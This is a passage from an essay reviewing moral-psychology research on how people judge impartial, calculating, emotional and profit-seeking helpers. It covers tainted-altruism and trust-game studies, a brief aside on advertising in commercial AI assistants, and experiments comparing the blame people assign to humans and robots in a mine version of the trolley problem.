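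The predictability and commitment accounts overlap a good deal. In an interview for Kara-Yakoubian's *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* (2021), Turpin suggested that people may be wary of someone who makes calculated sacrifices because they suspect that the right offer would lead that person to betray them. This is close to the fear of a helper who opens the envelope to see how tempting it is to defect before deciding whether to help. The two accounts differ over a partner who is predictable but not committed to anyone, or committed but hard to predict.

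Turpin and colleagues' main result supports the predictability explanation, because the people who made the sacrifice became more acceptable without becoming more affectionate. But knowing what such a person would do may also have reassured participants that they would not be sacrificed next.

Levine and colleagues' figures support the commitment account. In their first study, 77% of participants expected the reasoning partner to defect, while 61% expected the emotional partner to cooperate. As a group, they were surer about the reasoning partner, yet participants in the second study cooperated with that kind of partner about half as often as with the emotional kind. Predictability doesn't make a partner useful if the partner is expected to defect. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett's finding that people think better of someone who approves of a sacrifice after a struggle is also hard to explain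 by predictability, because a person who is torn should be harder to predict.

Predictability probably matters, but mainly once people expect the partner to treat them well. How much it matters for helpers is unclear, because Turpin and colleagues studied only decisions about killing. Turpin wondered whether a friend who gives presents at unpredictable times is worse than one who gives them on schedule.

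Anyone who knows how many people need help, and how badly, can predict exactly what a strictly impartial helper will do. His mother doesn't know who else will need him next weekend, so she can't predict whether he will come to help her. The partner-choice account could therefore explain why she would find him a disappointing son while voters found him a reliable president. But it also implies that he could satisfy her by setting aside a day for her in advance, and she might still wish that he wanted to come.

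### Whether observers are enforcing duties

The commitment and predictability accounts both assume that observers are looking for a good partner. Observers may instead be holding people to their duties, as McManus et al.'s obligation account would suggest. When someone behaves badly, others can try to change the behaviour, for example by punishing it (partner control), or avoid the person (partner choice). Myers (2022) reports that harmful acts lead to partner control and impure acts to partner choice.

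Participants rated Janet and Susan as worse friends than women who helped their relatives, but equally moral. These ratings look more like avoidance than a response to harm. If people treat neglecting a relative as a kind of harm, they should want to tell Janet off for leaving her mother alone, then forgive her once she visits. However, participants had no option to tell either woman off.

Participants thought less of the professor who favoured her cousin's daughter, and enforcement explains this more simply than partner choice does. Partner choice could explain it too, because someone who plays favourites may be a poor partner for anyone who isn't a favourite. But almost any fault makes a person a worse partner, so the same argument could defend the theory against nearly any result.

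Cases in which every helper has fulfilled the same duty are more useful. The donors in Barasch and colleagues' research had all given, so participants had no neglected obligation to enforce, yet participants still preferred the emotional donors. Williams's husband also saved his wife, so if observers think less of him than of a husband who did so without stopping to think, the reason cannot be that he failed to save her.

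Observers could still be blaming the husband for what he failed to feel. Barasch and colleagues cite research in which people reacted with moral outrage to someone who did not show the expected emotion. If a husband owes his wife love as well as rescue, he can pull her out of the water and still have neglected a duty. Observers who hold him to that duty would be demanding the love that, on Frank's account, she should have looked for before she married him.

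## Helpers with commercial or mixed motives

Suppose a third colleague, Paul, joins Ruth and Daniel in driving the patient to hospital. He drives on Fridays and gets the patient there on time, but he does it because the patient's daughter is his manager and he wants a promotion.

Neither Daniel nor Paul can promise to keep coming. Daniel would stop if somebody else needed him more, and Paul would stop once he had the promotion. People hold both motives against a helper, but in different ways. Everett and colleagues' participants gave the person who sided with the charity more credit for altruism, but preferred the other person as a friend. Paul loses the credit for altruism as well. *How Donor Motives Shape Third-Party Perceptions* (2026) distinguishes an authentic desire to benefit others, which includes both generosity and justice, from a selfish desire for personal gain. Daniel's principle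 would therefore count as a desire to benefit others, as kindness does, while Paul's ambition would count as selfish.

Ruth's affection is harder to place. Lin-Healy and Small (2012), in *Cheapened altruism*, found that a personal tie can cost a donor some credit even when the donor has nothing to gain. Participants read a profile of someone who had given to a leukaemia charity and who had either lost a friend to the disease or never known anyone who died of it. The researchers chose a dead friend deliberately. The donation could not help the friend, the friend could not return the favour, and the donor, unlike a relative, had no reason to fear an inherited risk. These were the average ratings in the second study, which had 159 participants:

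| Rating (1–7) | Donor had known no victim | Donor's best friend had died |
|---|---|---|
| Nice, altruistic, kind and generous | 5.55 | 4.91 |
| Selfishly motivated | 2.46 | 3.25 |
| Loyal and appealing as a friend | 5.04 | 5.43 |

The first gap corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.7, and the last to a $d$ of about 0.4 in the opposite direction. Participants also thought the bereaved donor was less likely to donate blood, give away old clothes or give money to a homeless person. In a third study, participants thought such donors gave partly to relieve their guilt about the friend's death, which may explain this judgment. The experiments on grandmothers found much the same trade-off between friendship and altruism.

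In four studies with 1,882 people, Loustau, McManus and colleagues (2023) found that participants judged helping out of virtue to be morally better than helping for the sake of a relationship, which they judged better than helping to improve one's reputation. If Daniel's principle counts as virtue, people should rank him first for moral goodness, then Ruth, then Paul.

### Doing some good and doing none

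Unsurprisingly, Paul gets less credit than Ruth. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) made the stronger claim that people can think worse of someone who does good for gain than of someone who seeks the same gain without doing any good. They call this the tainted-altruism effect and tested it in four experiments.

In the first, a man wants to win a woman's affection, so he volunteers for several hours a week where she works. Some participants read that she worked at a homeless shelter and others that it was a coffee shop. Both groups read that he did a good job. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated his morality at an average of 4.75 at the shelter and 5.62 at the coffee shop, which implies a $d$ of about 0.45. The two groups gave similar ratings for how much good he did. A third group read both stories. They thought he did more good at the shelter (6.46 against 4.90) and rated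 him about equally moral in the two places.

The second experiment resembles the case of Daniel Pallotta, whose for-profit company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years and earned him nearly $400,000 a year. When the public found out, the company collapsed, and by Pallotta's account donations from one annual fundraiser fell from $71 million to $11 million. Newman and Cain asked 93 people to imagine choosing a promoter to raise money. One promoter took 5% of what he raised, and the other charged a flat $10,000. In one choice, the first would raise $1.1 million and earn $55,000, while the second would raise $1 million.

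Participants who imagined running a charity gave up an average of $173,470 in donations to avoid hiring the promoter who took a share, compared with $59,090 in investment for those who imagined running a corporation that needed money from investors. The answers varied widely, so the exact difference is uncertain. The charity group also rated the promoter as less moral (5.53 compared with 6.24), although he offered both groups the same terms.

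Newman and Cain attribute these results to the comparisons people make. When someone does good for gain, observers compare the helper unfavorably with a person who would have done the same good without personal gain. They don't think of charity when someone only seeks gain, so they have no higher standard to apply.

The third experiment tested this explanation with 145 people. A department store owner called Mulberry spends several million dollars to bring in customers, either by giving the money to a children's hospital for the publicity or by buying advertising. Some participants were also reminded of his other option. If they had read about the donation, they were told that he could have bought advertising, which would have given nothing to charity. If they had read about the advertising, they were told that he could have donated the money.

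In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) registered their plans in advance and repeated this experiment with 501 Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. The table gives Mulberry's average ratings in both versions, on a scale from 1 to 9. The ratings combine how ethical he seemed with how much participants liked and approved of him.

| What participants read | Newman and Cain | Alcala and colleagues |
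|---|---|---|
| He donated | 5.70 | 5.28 |
| He bought advertising | 6.34 | 6.76 |
| He donated, with the reminder | 6.53 | 6.56 |
| He bought advertising, with the reminder | 5.49 | 5.58 |

Without a reminder, the penalty for donating was borderline in the original experiment and large in the repeat ($d$ = 0.84). With a reminder, the penalty reversed, because participants thought better of the donor and worse of the advertiser. Newman told the Association for Psychological Science that the effect can be "framed away". But the reminders began with "Keep in mind", so some participants may have taken them as a hint about what to answer.

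The fourth experiment used a real company, the clothing firm Gap, which in 2006 pledged half the profits from certain products to fight HIV/AIDS and malaria. Participants who read about the pledge rated Gap's morality at 7.12 on average, compared with 5.86 among those who read nothing about charity. The rating was 5.93 when participants also read that Gap kept the other half, and 6.91 when a further sentence pointed out that Gap need not have donated anything. So mentioning the profit removed almost all the moral credit for the donation, but it didn't make Gap seem less moral than when charity wasn't mentioned. Participants who read about the profit did rate Gap lower for liking, trust and willingness to buy its products than those who read nothing about charity (5.16 against 5.74), though a difference of that size between two groups of about fifty could easily be due to chance.

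### How well the effect has held up

The replications are encouraging. Alcala and colleagues also repeated the experiment on promoters and again found that people who imagined running a charity rated the promoter as less moral (5.16 against 5.74). The original rules for excluding participants who seemed confused or inconsistent removed 30% of the sample, but the result was nearly the same with everyone included. Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, replicated the shelter story with 798 people and found average morality ratings of 4.63 for the shelter and 5.33 for the coffee shop ($d$ = 0.39). FORRT's online atlas records one replication of Newman and Cain and counts it as a success.

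These effects are several times larger than the loss of trust that Engeler and Raihani found when helpers checked the cost. People therefore seem to mind a helper gaining from the act much more than a helper checking the cost, although the comparison is rough because one set of studies used ratings and the other used money.

People often give surprisingly little moral credit for good done for gain, but whether they rate it below doing no good depends on what the comparison person does. In one of Hafenbrädl's experiments, a resort owner cleaned up a polluted beach to attract tourists and advertised it. Participants rated him as more moral than an owner who built a road to his resort (6.68 against 6.09). He scored lower only after a statistical adjustment for how much good each owner had done. In a second version, with 601 people, the other owner refurbished his kitchen and pool instead, and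 the owner who advertised his clean beach scored lower without any adjustment (6.53 against 7.15).

### Money, reputation and pleasure

Most people who help get something out of it, if only a pleasant feeling. Carlson and Zaki (2018), in *Good deeds gone bad*, compared different kinds of gain and distinguished gains the helper sought from those that merely followed. In one story, Jane gives blood. Some participants read that she did it to get a gift card, impress her friends, feel good or help someone in need. Others read that one of these things happened as a result. Another group read only that she gave blood, and another read about a neutral act such as going to the cinema.

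Participants rated each person from −5 (extremely selfish) to +5 (extremely altruistic). The averages below come from the second study (406 participants). The first study (287 participants) gave very similar results for the helpers.

| Benefit | Helper's motive | Side effect of helping |
|---|---|---|
| Material, such as a gift card | −0.96 | 2.66 |
| Social, such as impressing friends | −0.48 | 2.65 |
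| Emotional, such as feeling good | 2.89 | 3.22 |
| Help for someone else | 3.80 | 3.25 |

When the story didn't mention a helper's motives or benefits, the helper scored 3.27, so participants assumed a good deed was sincere unless they had reason to think otherwise. People doing something neutral scored 0.32. Jane therefore seemed more selfish if she gave blood for a gift card than if she watched a film. But the scale measures only selfishness and altruism, and someone could think Jane selfish on this occasion without thinking her a worse person than a film-goer. In *Replication and extension of Carlson and Zaki (2018)*, Harrell and Traeger (2026) reproduced the original study's main findings, including the lower ratings for self-interested helpers than for people who didn't help.

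Helpers were still penalized when money or praise was only a side effect, but much less ($d$ of about 0.3) than when it was the motive ($d$ of more than 2.6). Lin-Healy and Small similarly found in *Nice Guys Finish Last and Guys in Last Are Nice* (2013) that participants thought helpers who benefited were less benevolent than those who did not, even when chance alone decided who benefited. People seem to associate real altruism with sacrifice so strongly that a lucky helper looks less kind, which is hard to defend as a judgment about motives.

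Pleasure did not lower people's judgments of the helper when it was a side effect, and lowered them fairly little when it was the motive ($d$ = 0.65). Carlson and Zaki suggest that this is because emotional dispositions are stable. Jane may stop giving blood for a gift card when the clinic runs out of cards, but if she gives because it makes her feel good, she will probably still feel that way next year. Her pleasure also depends on somebody else being better off, whereas she could get a gift card in many other ways. This fits the earlier finding by Barasch and colleagues that people take a donor's emotion as an honest sign of concern.

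Some emotional rewards reassure observers less than others. The bereaved donors in the leukaemia studies got less credit because participants thought they were trying to make themselves feel better. Relief from guilt may seem less likely to last than enjoyment, and it comes from the donor's feelings about a friend rather than about the strangers who receive the money. No study covered here compared relief and enjoyment directly.

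### Hidden gains

Hafenbrädl offers another reason why helpers lose so little credit for enjoying what they do. His theory is that people reserve social rewards, such as praise, trust and status, for those who sacrifice something to help. A good deed normally counts as a claim to these rewards, so if the helper turns out to have gained from it, observers believe he has claimed more than he deserves and think less of him, as they would of a cheat. A helper who enjoys helping has already had his reward and isn't taking praise under false pretences.

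In an experiment, 401 people rated the morality of helpers with different motives on a scale from 1 to 9. They rated those who helped to win praise, liking, trust or status about 1.4 points lower than people who bought a novel or went for a hike. Helpers who wanted to feel good scored higher than this comparison group, and those who wanted to think of themselves as highly moral scored about the same.

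The theory predicts that helpers can avoid the penalty by admitting what they gain. Hafenbrädl added a version of the shelter story in which the man tells the woman at his interview that he is only there because he wants to date her. His morality rating was then almost the same at the shelter (5.07) as at the coffee shop (5.09). In another experiment, 1,195 people rated a drug company owner who asks investors for a loan. She plans to give a drug away in poor countries and also expects to make $7 million from it. She scored 6.32 if she told investors about the free drugs but not the profit, and 7.99 if she mentioned both. An owner with no charitable plan scored 7.45.

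Reminding participants that the owner could have skipped the charitable plan raised her rating to 7.19 if she had kept quiet about the profit, but made no clear difference if she had disclosed it. Hafenbrädl concludes that people already make this more generous comparison when a helper is honest, so disclosure has the same effect as Newman and Cain's reminder.

In the last experiment, players in a trust game could send up to 30 cents of real money to a partner. They chose an amount before they knew anything about the partner and again after learning whether the partner had given a bonus payment to charity. Some partners had refused at first and donated only when the experimenter offered them a larger bonus for doing so.

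| What 1,522 players learned about the partner | Average change in the amount sent |
|---|---|
| Donated only for the larger bonus, and announced the donation without mentioning it | −5.6 cents |
| Donated only for the larger bonus, and admitted it | −2.6 cents |
| Refused to donate, and sent a friendly greeting | −4.6 cents |
| Refused to donate, and admitted it | −6.8 cents |
| Donated at once, and announced it | +0.9 cents |
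| Nothing about donations | +1.1 cents |

Admitting the bonus recovered about half of the lost trust. Honesty alone does not explain this, because partners who admitted refusing to donate lost trust by doing so. Players' trust in the partner who concealed the bonus and the one who refused to donate differed by only one cent, which could be chance. With money at stake, then, players trusted the two roughly equally, and the strong form of the effect, in which doing some good is judged worse than doing none, did not clearly appear.

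In the trust game, players sent less to partners who admitted the bonus than to partners they knew nothing about. This does not quite support Hafenbrädl's claim that good deeds carry no risk of moral penalty as long as the motive is transparent. However, the partners who admitted the bonus had also refused to donate at first, which may be what the players held against them.

### A mistake or a sensible precaution

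Sick children are better off if Mulberry gives his millions to the hospital than if he spends them on advertising, so Newman and Cain call the penalty a bias. Some of their participants seem to have agreed, since those who compared the shelter with the coffee shop stopped thinking worse of the man at the shelter. The bias can also reduce donations, because participants who avoided the promoter gave up money that would have gone to their own charity.

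People sometimes rate helpers who want social rewards below people doing something neutral, such as hiking or buying books, even when they see both. In Hafenbrädl's experiment on different motives, each participant rated both kinds of people, and 76% gave the helpers lower average ratings. The man at the coffee shop is a fairer comparison, though, because he was trying to impress someone and the hikers and book-buyers were not.

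People defend the penalty by pointing to what the helper will do next. Carlson and Zaki note that a selfish motive suggests someone is generous only under certain conditions. The patient can reasonably expect fewer lifts from Paul after the promotion, which would justify trusting him less than Ruth. But it doesn't justify thinking less of him than of a colleague who washes the manager's car to get the same promotion. Neither man will drive the patient after being promoted, and Paul has at least done so until then.

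Perceived deception could explain the rest. Alcala and colleagues added a question about it, and participants thought Mulberry was much more deceptive when he donated than when he bought advertising (5.06 against 3.36). Washing the car is plainly an attempt to please the manager, while driving her father to hospital could pass for kindness. Hafenbrädl argues that penalising people like Paul is useful, because praise would stop encouraging help that requires sacrifice if people could also earn it for help that benefits them.

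This argument works less well for the promoter. He told the charity how he made his money, and participants still avoided him. Perhaps they worried that the charity's donors would not know about his profit. Even so, turning him down could be a mistake even if the charity rightly suspects that he cares nothing for its cause. He earns more when the charity does, so he has a selfish reason to work hard for it, at least while the contract lasts. Penalizing selfish motives makes more sense when people are choosing a friend, who will have to help even when there is nothing to gain.

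### Assistants that companies sell

A company that sells an AI assistant is in a similar position to the promoter, because it makes money by being useful. Participants in these experiments judged people and ordinary businesses, so what follows about assistants is an inference.

Charging for help need not count against a company. In the corporate version of the experiment on promoters, participants rated a man who openly worked for profit at 6.24 out of 9 for morality. A subscription is a similar exchange, and the user knows what the company gets from it. The company takes a bigger risk if it presents the assistant as a friend who cares about the user. That invites a comparison with a friend who would help for free, just as Mulberry's donation invited a comparison with a sincere donor.

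Advertising also gives users grounds to doubt the advice itself, as well as the motive behind it. If an assistant recommends a hotel because the hotel paid for the recommendation, the user may end up in a worse hotel, whereas the children's hospital can spend Mulberry's money whatever his reasons for giving it. Doubting the advice would be reasonable even for someone who thinks the tainted-altruism effect is a mistake.

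Hafenbrädl's results suggest that users would find a labelled advertisement less deceptive than a hidden one, but that the label would restore only some of their trust, since players remained wary of partners who admitted being paid. A user who sees the label learns that the hotel paid, but not which hotel the assistant would have recommended without the payment.

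## Whether impartial and calculating helpers are in fact less reliable

Players in Hafenbrädl's trust game sent less money to partners who had given to charity for a bonus, even when those partners admitted it. Sending less protected the players only if such partners would have kept more of the money, and observers can wrongly judge a kind of helper undependable even when they all agree.

The impression that impartial helpers are less reliable is partly true, almost by definition. A son who always goes where the need is greatest will sometimes leave his mother on her own, and she is right to expect it. It is less obvious that people who say they favour the greater good act on that principle, or that they are worse partners in other respects, such as returning money.

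Helpers who check the cost before helping do seem to be less reliable. Jordan and colleagues found this, though the difference was small when Engeler and Raihani repeated the experiment. Helpers who checked how much good their help would do, which is closer to what Daniel does, were not clearly less reliable.

### How people who favour the greater good behave

In the prisoner's dilemma that Everett and colleagues ran, participants gave their own answer to a moral dilemma before they learned their partner's. Among those who put the greater good first, by favouring the charity over the grandson or approving of the fatal vaccine test, 77% cooperated, compared with 64% of the others.

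The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison ($p$ = 0.016) but not in the full analysis, which takes account of the partner's answer and the type of dilemma. Breaking the figures down by partner shows why:

| Participant's own answer | Cooperated if the partner put the greater good first | Cooperated if the partner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Put the greater good first | 81% | 72% |
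| Favoured the relative or refused the sacrifice | 55% | 73% |

Participants who put the greater good first and those who did not were equally cooperative toward partners who had favoured the relative or refused the sacrifice. The two groups differed only toward partners who had put the greater good first, because participants who disagreed with those partners cooperated less. Everett and colleagues found no evidence that people who reject the greater good are more cooperative in general.

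They caution that cooperating in this game takes both goodwill and an expectation that the partner will cooperate, so someone who defects may be protecting himself against a partner he distrusts. They also note that the partner was an anonymous stranger whom the participant would never meet again. People who believe in special obligations think they owe most to those close to them, so a single round with a stranger doesn't test whether they are more loyal friends.

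The second caution is reasonable, but if refusing a sacrifice shows only how somebody treats friends, then participants had no good reason to send less money to strangers who accepted one. The defence therefore applies better to the ratings of friends and spouses than to the results of the games.

The study is also only weak evidence about impartial givers. About 130 of the 485 participants put the greater good first, but only about 50 of them did so by favouring the charity, and the rest by approving of a killing.

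### Expected and actual generosity

The better evidence comes from experiments that measured both expectations and behaviour, although these too used sacrificial dilemmas. Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *Trust, trolleys and social dilemmas*, confirmed the finding by Everett, Pizarro and Crockett that people who refuse the sacrifice are trusted more. According to the summary in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2018), whether the refusers' behaviour matched expectations depended on the game. In a trust game, people who refused the sacrifice were no more trustworthy than people who accepted it. In a public goods game, where each of four players can contribute to a pot that benefits the whole group, those who refused were expected to contribute more and did.

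The money in both games was hypothetical, so participants could say they would contribute without losing anything. Capraro and colleagues therefore used real money, though only 20 cents. (The "deontological" judgments in their title are those that follow a rule, such as one against killing, even when breaking it would have better results.) Their dilemma was the trapdoor version of the footbridge case.

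In the first study, one group learned how a partner had answered the dilemma and then decided whether to send that partner their 20 cents, which would become 60. Another group answered the dilemma themselves and decided how much of the 60 cents to return. The second study used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum with a stranger who has no say. Some participants divided the money, and others guessed how much someone who had refused or accepted the sacrifice would give.

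| Measure | Person who refused the sacrifice | Person who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| First players who trusted this person with their 20 cents | 69% | 58% |
| Share of the 60 cents that this person returned | 33% | 34% |
| Share of 20 cents that others expected this person to give away | 30% | 24% |
| Share that this person gave away | 22% | 24% |

A third of 60 cents is 20 cents, so a first player who sent the money got it back, on average, from either kind of partner and gained almost nothing. In the dictator game, observers correctly guessed how much people who accepted the sacrifice would give, but overestimated how much those who refused it would give.

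The evidence on behaviour is rather limited, because only 72 people returned money in the first study and 146 divided it in the second. Samples of those sizes would usually detect a difference only if $d$ were at least about 0.7 in the first study and 0.5 in the second, and most effects in this field are smaller. Capraro and colleagues calculate a probability above 90% that the two kinds of people do not differ at all, but their method gives little weight to small differences. The test of whether expectations and behaviour diverge narrowly reached significance in the first study ($p$ = 0.041) and narrowly missed it in the second ($p$ = 0.081).

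Some of the published statistics also look wrong. The second study's test of the guesses repeats the numbers from the first, and the first study's percentages are closer together than the accompanying test implies. These apparent errors matter less for the finding that people trust those who refuse the sacrifice, because other experiments have found the same. The evidence for the more surprising claim, that this trust is undeserved, is a lack of difference in small samples playing for very small sums.

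These results also don't apply directly to impartial helpers, because accepting instrumental harm and believing in impartial beneficence are almost unrelated in most people, so someone who would open the trapdoor may never have given to charity.

### Answers to dilemmas and real decisions

An answer to an imaginary dilemma might not predict what someone would do in a real one. Roets, Bostyn and Sevenhant (2018), in *Of Mice, and Men, and Trolleys*, tested this with 208 participants, whose decision appeared to determine which mice would get electric shocks, though the shocks were fake. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict their decisions, but did predict some of the thoughts and feelings that went with those decisions. People were also more likely to refuse to do harm in hypothetical dilemmas than in the real one.

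If people's answers to trolley dilemmas don't predict how they treat mice, it seems unlikely that they predict how people will treat a spouse. But the mouse result is disputed. In *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) compared the real decision with a hypothetical version of the same mouse dilemma and found no significant difference in how well people's moral preferences predicted their choices. The preferences may therefore be poor predictors of any single choice, real or hypothetical. Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice* that they had given the hypothetical version to a second, smaller sample. A comparison with a small sample can easily miss a real difference, so the lack of a significant one doesn't settle the matter.

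### Trust that follows agreement

People's trust could also depend on agreement rather than character. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, argue that observers mostly trust people who would make the same choice they would.

Earlier experiments relied on a few dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, in which most people refuse the sacrifice. Bostyn and colleagues wrote 32 versions of a new dilemma, in which a doctor at a military hospital can save patients from a gas leak by letting the gas flow into a room where a soldier is on guard. The versions varied whether there were three or ten patients, whether the gas was deadly or only painful, and whether the doctor had caused the leak. They also varied whether the doctor had to act to redirect the gas and whether harming the soldier was a means of saving the patients or a side effect.

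Each participant played trust games with eight partners, four who had accepted harming the soldier and four who had refused. Most participants favoured harming the soldier, and on average participants placed more trust in the partners who had accepted it, which reverses the usual finding. But participants on both sides placed more trust in partners who agreed with them. Those who favoured harming the soldier rated partners who had accepted it about 1.2 points higher on a 5-point trust scale than partners who had refused, and sent them 2.7 more of their 10 credits. Those who opposed it rated partners who had refused about 0.8 points higher and sent them 1.5 more credits. Of the five features of the story, the number of patients affected the gap in trust most, but changed it by only about 0.2 points.

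The study has its own weaknesses. It used only one basic story, and it excluded 470 of the 1,400 people recruited, mostly because they failed a question that the researchers admit may have been confusing. Including them makes little difference to the results. Participants also gave their own opinion just after deciding how much to trust each partner. Some may have adjusted their opinion to match that decision, which would exaggerate the effect of agreement.

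However, a pilot study with 272 people found the same split in two other dilemmas. Partners who refused the sacrifice still did better overall in the footbridge case, while those who accepted it did better in a case where flooding a small town would save a larger one. *Deontologists, Utilitarians, and Predictability* (Daily Nous, 2021) quotes a related result from the research on predictable partners, that participants thought people were more moral and more predictable when they made the choice participants preferred. Predictability still had a separate effect.

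Agreement could also explain an exception in the original research by Everett, Pizarro and Crockett. In one of their stories, a wounded soldier about to be captured asks a comrade to kill him to spare him torture. Participants trusted people who approved of the killing more than people who did not. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett attributed this to the soldier's consent. Bostyn and colleagues point out that most people approve of this killing, so participants would produce the same result by trusting people who agree with them.

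The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that people who refuse to sacrifice someone gain trust in cases where most observers would also refuse, such as the footbridge case. Bostyn and colleagues did not study impartial helpers. Observers' agreement with the choice seems to explain less of the penalty those helpers face, as the similar results for the lonely mother and the grandson suggested.

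If people do trust those who agree with them, it is harder to see their trust as an accurate judgment of character. Suppose Priya and Mark are each deciding how much to trust a stranger called Leo. Priya and Leo would both redirect the gas, but Mark would not, so Priya sends Leo most of her credits and Mark sends him few. Leo doesn't know their opinions, so he has no reason to treat them differently, and his answer about the gas can't make him both more and less trustworthy than other people. Their judgments might be better founded if they were choosing someone to live with, because people who share values may quarrel less.

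### People who really do put strangers first

How people behave when they give up a great deal for strangers is better evidence than opinions about dilemmas. *From Moral Psychology to Methods Morale* (McManus, 2023) begins with one such person, a man described in Larissa MacFarquhar's *Strangers Drowning* (2015), who devoted his life to living among people with leprosy and caring for them. When his wife fell seriously ill, she and their sick baby had to travel for treatment without him. He wrote to her that he should have been with her, but that she would not have wanted him to leave his patients without care.

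His wife had good reason to think him less dependable than another husband, though his patients had good reason to think him more dependable. Peter Singer's spending on his mother's care suggests that someone who argues for impartiality can still be dependable to family. Neither man is typical, and people may remember their stories partly because they are extreme.

The form of the gift probably matters too. Someone who pledges a tenth of her income to charity has decided how much strangers will get, and can spend her evenings and the rest of her money on her family. A man who gives a kidney to a stranger can't later give it to his brother, but once he recovers, he has lost nothing else that his brother is likely to need. The man who cared for people with leprosy gave his time and presence, which his wife also needed, and there was no fixed point at which he had given enough.

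It also matters whether impartial people care less about their families or only more about everyone else. Suppose most people's concern is 8 out of 10 for a parent and 2 for a stranger. One impartial person might feel 8 and 5, and another 6 and 4. Both spread their concern more evenly than most people do, but only the second cares less about a parent. Earp and colleagues found more even concern among believers in impartial beneficence, which would fit either pattern. McManus and colleagues' results on obligations to relatives fit the first somewhat better. But someone who feels 8 and 5 may still leave a parent alone to help strangers if enough of them need it.

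These findings are about what people think they and others should do. To learn what impartial givers actually do, a researcher could ask their parents and siblings how often the givers visit, and ask the same of the families of similar people who give little. The answers would have to cover several years, since a donor who has just given away $10,000 might be unusually short of money for a relative's emergency, or unusually keen to show that the family still comes first.

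### Group averages and individual people

Most findings about impartial helpers are differences between averages, and McManus warns that these do not reveal how many people show the effect. Suppose 100 people rate John twice, once when he helps his cousin and once when he helps a stranger instead, and his average rating is 0.4 points lower the second time. Perhaps 40 of them take off a point and the other 60 see no difference. Or perhaps 60 take off a point, 20 see no difference and 20 add a point because they admire him for helping the stranger. Both patterns give the same average, but in the second, most people think less of John for passing over his cousin. Researchers can't tell which pattern they have if each participant reads only one version, as in most of these experiments.

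McManus re-examined the hypothesis from his work on obligation that people give extra credit for helping a lone stranger but less credit for choosing a stranger over a relative. The averages had supported it, but in the individual answers it consistently described only a minority of participants. He also found that most psychologists misread the usual analyses as showing how common an effect is.

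Most people may still think less of a helper who passes over a relative, because a person fits the hypothesis only by showing both this penalty and the extra credit. If 60% of people showed the penalty and 50% showed the extra credit, and the two were unrelated, only 30% would show both. The extra credit was the weaker finding from the start, so it may be the part that many people don't show.

Averages are just as poor a guide to individual helpers. Suppose the gap in cooperation that Everett and colleagues found, 77% against 64%, were real and held everywhere. Two people picked at random, one from each group, would still behave the same way about 58% of the time. In another 15% of pairs, only the person from the less cooperative group would cooperate. An observer who chose partners by their answers to a moral dilemma would do only slightly better than one who chose by tossing a coin.

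## The different norms people apply to robots and AI

Apart from a few companies, all the helpers described so far were people. Observers guessed at these people's empathy, loyalties and private motives from their actions. Most of us doubt that a robot has any of these, so we might judge it differently for making the same choice.

### The runaway train in the mine

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, reported the first comparison of moral judgments about humans and robots, from two online experiments with 316 people. They moved the trolley problem to a coal mine. Four miners are in a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will soon hit a wall. A repairman checking the rail control system can save them by switching the train onto a side rail, where it will kill a miner working in a noise-blocking headset. Other participants read the same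 story with an advanced repair robot in place of the repairman.

Participants answered separate questions about whether it was permissible to switch the train and how much blame the repairman or robot deserved. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) explain why the two answers can differ. People can judge whether an action is permissible before anyone takes it. They assign blame afterwards, when they also consider the agent's intentions and reasons and whether the agent could have prevented the outcome. For example, drivers are not allowed to hit parked cars, but a driver who skids into one on black ice may deserve hardly any blame.

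Participants thought the sacrifice was more permissible for the robot than for the repairman. They blamed the repairman more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot about equally for both. Malle and Scheutz later described the pattern more strongly, saying that people blame humans more for action and robots more for inaction. They call this the human-robot asymmetry. The two descriptions differ slightly about the robot, but in both, acting adds more blame for a human than for a robot.

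### What the robot looks like

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) added drawings to the story because people could picture an "advanced repair robot" in many different ways. The drawings showed a man, a human-looking robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI system that watched the mine through cameras. The three experiments had 633, 941 and 423 participants, divided among many versions.

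Participants rated blame on a 100-point slider. The table shows how much more blame they gave for acting than for not acting. A negative number means they gave more blame for not acting.

| Experiment | Human | Mechanical or undrawn robot | Asymmetry (human minus robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, neutral wording | 20.1 | −7.4 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| 3, text only | 30.7 | 0 | 30.7 |
| 3, with a drawing | 17.7 | −5.1 | 22.8 |

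The asymmetry almost disappeared in the second experiment, which Malle and Scheutz report as a failure to replicate. They call the effect relatively small, and it is hard to measure precisely because individual ratings varied so much. The test results imply a margin of error of about 22 points either way in the first experiment and larger margins in both parts of the third. The published $p$ of 0.031 for the text-only comparison appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

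In the first experiment, most of the asymmetry came from people blaming the robot less than the man for switching the train. They gave the robot 24.0 points of blame for switching it and the man 47.9. The gap was much smaller when the robot or man left the train alone, at 31.4 points for the robot and 27.8 for the man.

Some of this leniency may not be real. Over a third of participants in the first experiment said that a machine isn't the kind of thing one can blame, and many of them set the slider to zero to express this. Their zeros lowered the robot's scores for both choices, which would exaggerate the leniency and hide some of the extra blame for standing by. Excluding these participants did not change the asymmetry.

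The drawings seemed to matter too. Participants blamed the human-looking robot and the stationary AI roughly as they blamed the man, more for acting than for not acting. Malle and Scheutz conclude that only the mechanical robot produces the asymmetry. But in the first experiment, the difference between the two robots could have been due to chance ($p$ = 0.11), so the evidence that a robot's appearance changes moral judgments is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

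Wording had a clearer effect. Some participants in the first experiment read that the agent had to decide whether to "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of whether to switch it onto the side rail. The asymmetry disappeared for these participants.

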